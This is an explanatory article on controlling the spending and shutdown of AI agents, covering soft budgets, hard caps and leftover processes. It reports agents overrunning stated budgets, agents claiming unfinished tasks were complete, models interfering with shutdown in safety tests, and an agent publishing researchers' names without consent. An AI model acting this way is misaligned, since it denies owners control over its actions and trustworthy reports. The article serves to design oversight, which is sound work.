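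OpenClaw treats an explicit stop of a sub-agent as final, so a proper stop is safer in this respect than a power cut. The supervising program can also attach a token to work in progress, and OpenClaw won't resume that work if the supervisor uses a different token at the next start. After cutting the power, an owner can also start the machine offline and delete the scheduled jobs and restart rules before reconnecting it.

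Cutting a computer's power doesn't stop work running on other machines. For example, Anthropic offers scheduled tasks that run on its servers and continue when the user's computer is off. The table shows how the main kinds of leftover process respond.

| Leftover process | If the operator ends the control group | If the operator unplugs the agent's machine | What ends it for good |
|---|---|---|---|
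| Script started by the agent | Ends | Ends, unless something restarts it | Ending the group and removing any restart rule |
| Job in the system's schedule | Continues | Stops until the machine restarts | Deleting it from the schedule |
| Program with a restart rule | May start again | Stops until the machine restarts | Turning off the rule, then ending the program |
| OpenClaw sub-agent | Stops, but may resume after a restart | Stops, but may resume after a restart | An explicit stop that includes sub-agents |
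| Scheduled task in the cloud | Continues | Continues | Deleting it from the cloud account |
| Rented server | Continues | Continues | Shutting it down through the provider |

Ash and Flux ran on separate machines. If the owner had shut down only Ash's machine, the conversation would have ended, but Flux's recurring job would have kept checking for messages from Ash.

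## Whether an agent can be left to limit itself

An owner can also tell an agent how much it may spend and rely on it to stay within that limit. An agent that knows its budget might plan its work, economise and finish cleanly, whereas a hard cap may cut it off halfway through a step. The objection is that the agent can ignore such a limit, which makes the limit especially unreliable for a runaway agent that is already misjudging its own progress.

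Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, use both methods. Their contract specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted tools, resource limits, deadline, success criteria and conditions for ending the run. A program tracks how much of each limit the agent has used and reports the highest percentage. If an agent has used 30% of its tokens, 50% of its time and 85% of its web searches, the program reports 85%. The program also puts the remaining budget in the prompt, which Ye and Tan call soft enforcement because the agent may ignore it. After each action, the program checks usage and halts the run if the agent has passed a limit, which they call hard enforcement.

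### Showing the agent its budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to do this, developed largely at Google. At the start, the program gives the agent rules for each stage of the budget. With at least 70% left, a research agent should send three to five varied queries at once. Between 10% and 30%, it should send one focused query, and below 10% it should use a tool only if it has to. After every tool result, the program adds a line showing the amounts used and remaining. An agent that has used 38 of its 50 searches sees that 12 remain, or 24%, so it should send one focused query at a time. The program does the counting because models often underestimate what they have used, as Liu and colleagues observe.

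Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a similar feature, still in beta, that shows Claude a running countdown of tokens. Anthropic calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Unlike the bill, the countdown counts each token only once, so the earlier run of 100 turns at 2,000 tokens each uses 200,000 tokens of the task budget, whether it costs $40.40 or, with caching, $2.98. A task budget therefore limits work better than it limits spending.

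For a hard limit, Anthropic recommends also setting a maximum output for each request. But that maximum doesn't limit the total across requests, so 100 requests of up to 128,000 tokens each could produce 12.8 million tokens and cost $256. A new user message starts a fresh task budget, so two agents that keep messaging each other could in principle get a new budget with every message. For now, though, the countdown still includes earlier messages that remain in the history.

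### What agents do with the information

Liu and colleagues compared agents with and without the running budget, under the same limit on tool calls. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed and the average cost per task.

| Task and model | Limit on tool calls | Completed without budget display | Completed with it | Cost without it | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 5.2¢ | 6.8¢ |
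| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 2.64¢ | 2.72¢ |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 2.89¢ | 3.04¢ |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.50¢ | 18.88¢ |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 21.59¢ | 23.31¢ |

The gain was largest in software repair with a 50-call budget. Agents that couldn't see their budget used 46 calls on average, so many probably ran out before submitting a repair. The gain was smaller with a 70-call budget, where fewer agents would have run out.

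In every row, the agents that saw their budget also spent slightly more. The display encourages them to "make the best use of the available resources". Without it, some agents gave up too early. In web research, the agent without the display stopped after about 14 of its 100 allowed searches. Encouraging agents to use the whole budget helps in such cases, but it could make a runaway agent more expensive if the stated budget is generous.

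Both groups also had a hard cap, so the experiment shows the benefit of adding a visible budget to that cap but does not test a visible budget alone.

Ye and Tan's best-known result has a similar problem. In their test, one agent wrote code while another tested it and asked for revisions. On 70 programming problems, agents under a contract could use 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and they saw how much of each they had used. In the comparison runs, the same agents had up to six rounds, no token limit and no budget information. The contract reduced average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 37 problems under it and 42 without it. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

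The limit of 50,000 tokens can't have produced the saving. One run of that length would have raised the variance, a measure of how much the runs differ, to about 31 million. Ye and Tan report 10.1 million, so no run under the contract reached the limit. The saving must have come from the tighter limits on rounds and model calls, the budget messages, or both, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

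### Whether agents keep to a stated budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested soft limits without a cutoff. Their agents carried out requests in simulated apps and saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before additional training, the larger of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and the leading commercial models may do better.

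Training helped, but the result depended on what the researchers rewarded. Suppose an agent near its limit has a 30% chance of finishing within the budget and will otherwise exceed it. If success within the budget earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, continuing is worth 0.3 points on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the agent learns to continue. If an overrun instead costs 1 point, continuing is worth

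0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4,

and the agent learns to give up. In this example, it should continue only if its chance of success is above 50%.

Agents trained with the penalty generally kept to their budgets best, though no training method made agents comply perfectly. But their rate of success within the budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method, compared with 3.3 points for agents trained without the penalty. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes agents hesitant near the limit.

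In 50 trials with research agents, Ye and Tan also saw one agent exceed the budget stated in its prompt. It used 56,000 tokens, 40% more than its budget of 40,000, and stopped only when the outside program halted it. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight token limits.

An agent that intends to stay within its budget also has to know how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on puzzles, web questions, software repair and warehouse management. They then replayed each run to the same model and asked at every turn how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. All five models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still classified the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.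 That figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

These judgements can still save money if a program acts on them. The researchers calculated that ending each run at the model's first "impossible" judgement would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.7, which gave up least readily, the rule would have stopped only 62 of 169 failed runs, so the agent's owner would still need another limit for the other 107.

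### An agent that could not stop replying

In another case study from *Agents of Chaos*, an agent decided to stop responding but couldn't. Ash, one of the two agents in the nine-day conversation described earlier, had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as too small. Ash deleted the names from its memory files and finally agreed to leave the chat server. According to Shapira and colleagues, it announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but replied again whenever another person addressed it.

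Ash had no way to block incoming messages or halt its own processing. Each new message made the program call the model, which replied again. Shapira and colleagues conclude that even an agent with perfect judgement would have failed without a mute function. Budget information wouldn't have helped either, because Ash had already decided to stop.

A developer can give the agent a tool that ends its run, as Lamb and colleagues did. When the agent uses it, the program must refuse to start another turn. But outsiders may persuade the agent to use the tool. The researcher who pressed Ash to leave was not its owner, and Ash agreed at once to stay when its owner said the server was Ash's own. The owner should therefore be able to start the agent again.

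A tool like this also works only if the agent chooses to use it. In some safety tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the final limit should be somewhere the agent can't change it.

### A soft limit below the hard cap

The two methods work well together because they serve different purposes. Suppose an owner is willing to spend $10 on a run. The program shows the agent a budget of $9 and keeps $1 for a handover, a short account of the work for whoever continues it. When the $9 is gone, the program asks for the handover. The program reserves the cost of each call in advance, as described earlier, and the hard cap ends the run at $10 whatever the agent is doing.

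At 2,000 tokens per turn and the uncached price used earlier, an agent has spent $9.02 on input after 47 turns. Its next call reads 96,000 tokens and costs $0.38. A 3,000-token handover adds $0.06, bringing the run's total to $9.46.

A reserve of 10% isn't always enough. If the agent reads a large documentation page of 25,000 tokens on every turn, it has spent $9.10 after 13 turns, and the next call would cost $1.40 for input alone. The hard cap would block that call, and the owner would get no handover. Before every ordinary call, the program should check that the call would leave enough money for the handover. In this example, it would ask for the handover after turn 12, when the agent has spent $7.80, and the run would end at $9.16. With full caching, the handover would cost about 20 to 25 cents.

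The agent may also ignore the request and spend the last dollar on more work. To prevent this, the program can refuse all tool calls after the soft limit except one that saves the handover. The owner can tell the agent that $1 of the $10 is reserved for the handover, so the arrangement doesn't depend on hiding the real limit.

A useful handover lists what the agent has finished, which files it has changed, which outside actions are incomplete and which processes are still running. Like a checkpoint, it needs to be compared with the actual files, because Shapira and colleagues found several cases of agents reporting a task as complete when it wasn't.

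Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown* describes this combination in a program that supervises agents. Each message to the agent begins with a line such as "$0.42 of $1.50", along with the tokens and steps left. If the agent exceeds the budget, a separate part of the program ends it with SIGKILL. According to the documentation, without the countdown the agent would start one more file or tool call just before it was killed.

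### A trial that would settle it

The experiments so far each cover part of the comparison.

| Experiment | Soft limit only | Hard cap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Tan, programming | No | No | Yes, compared with looser limits and no budget information |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lamb and colleagues | Yes | No | Estimated, by counting only successes within the budget |
| *Agent in a Bottle* | Yes, for runs the cap had ended | No | Yes |

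*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products. The researchers reran the runs that had ended when the budget ran out, this time stating the budget but not enforcing it. Some agents improved substantially, so the cap had limited their results. But 47 of all 60 runs still did clearly worse than the underlying model working directly, compared with 48 before, so most of the weak results had other causes.

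A better trial would give the same long tasks to three groups of agents, one with a soft limit, one with a hard cap and one with both. It would record how many tasks each group completed, how much it spent and how far it exceeded the budget. It should also vary the budget, since a generous one hardly tests restraint. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) varies the budget for GPT-5.4, with one level below the cost of the more expensive way to do a task and two above it.

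The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in completion from 60% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 runs.

Three groups would cost up to about $46,000 at up to $10 a run, and more if the agents with only a soft limit overspent. Giving every group the same tasks would reduce the number of runs needed. The researchers could also have a new agent continue each unfinished run, with and without the handover, to find out whether it is worth the dollar.
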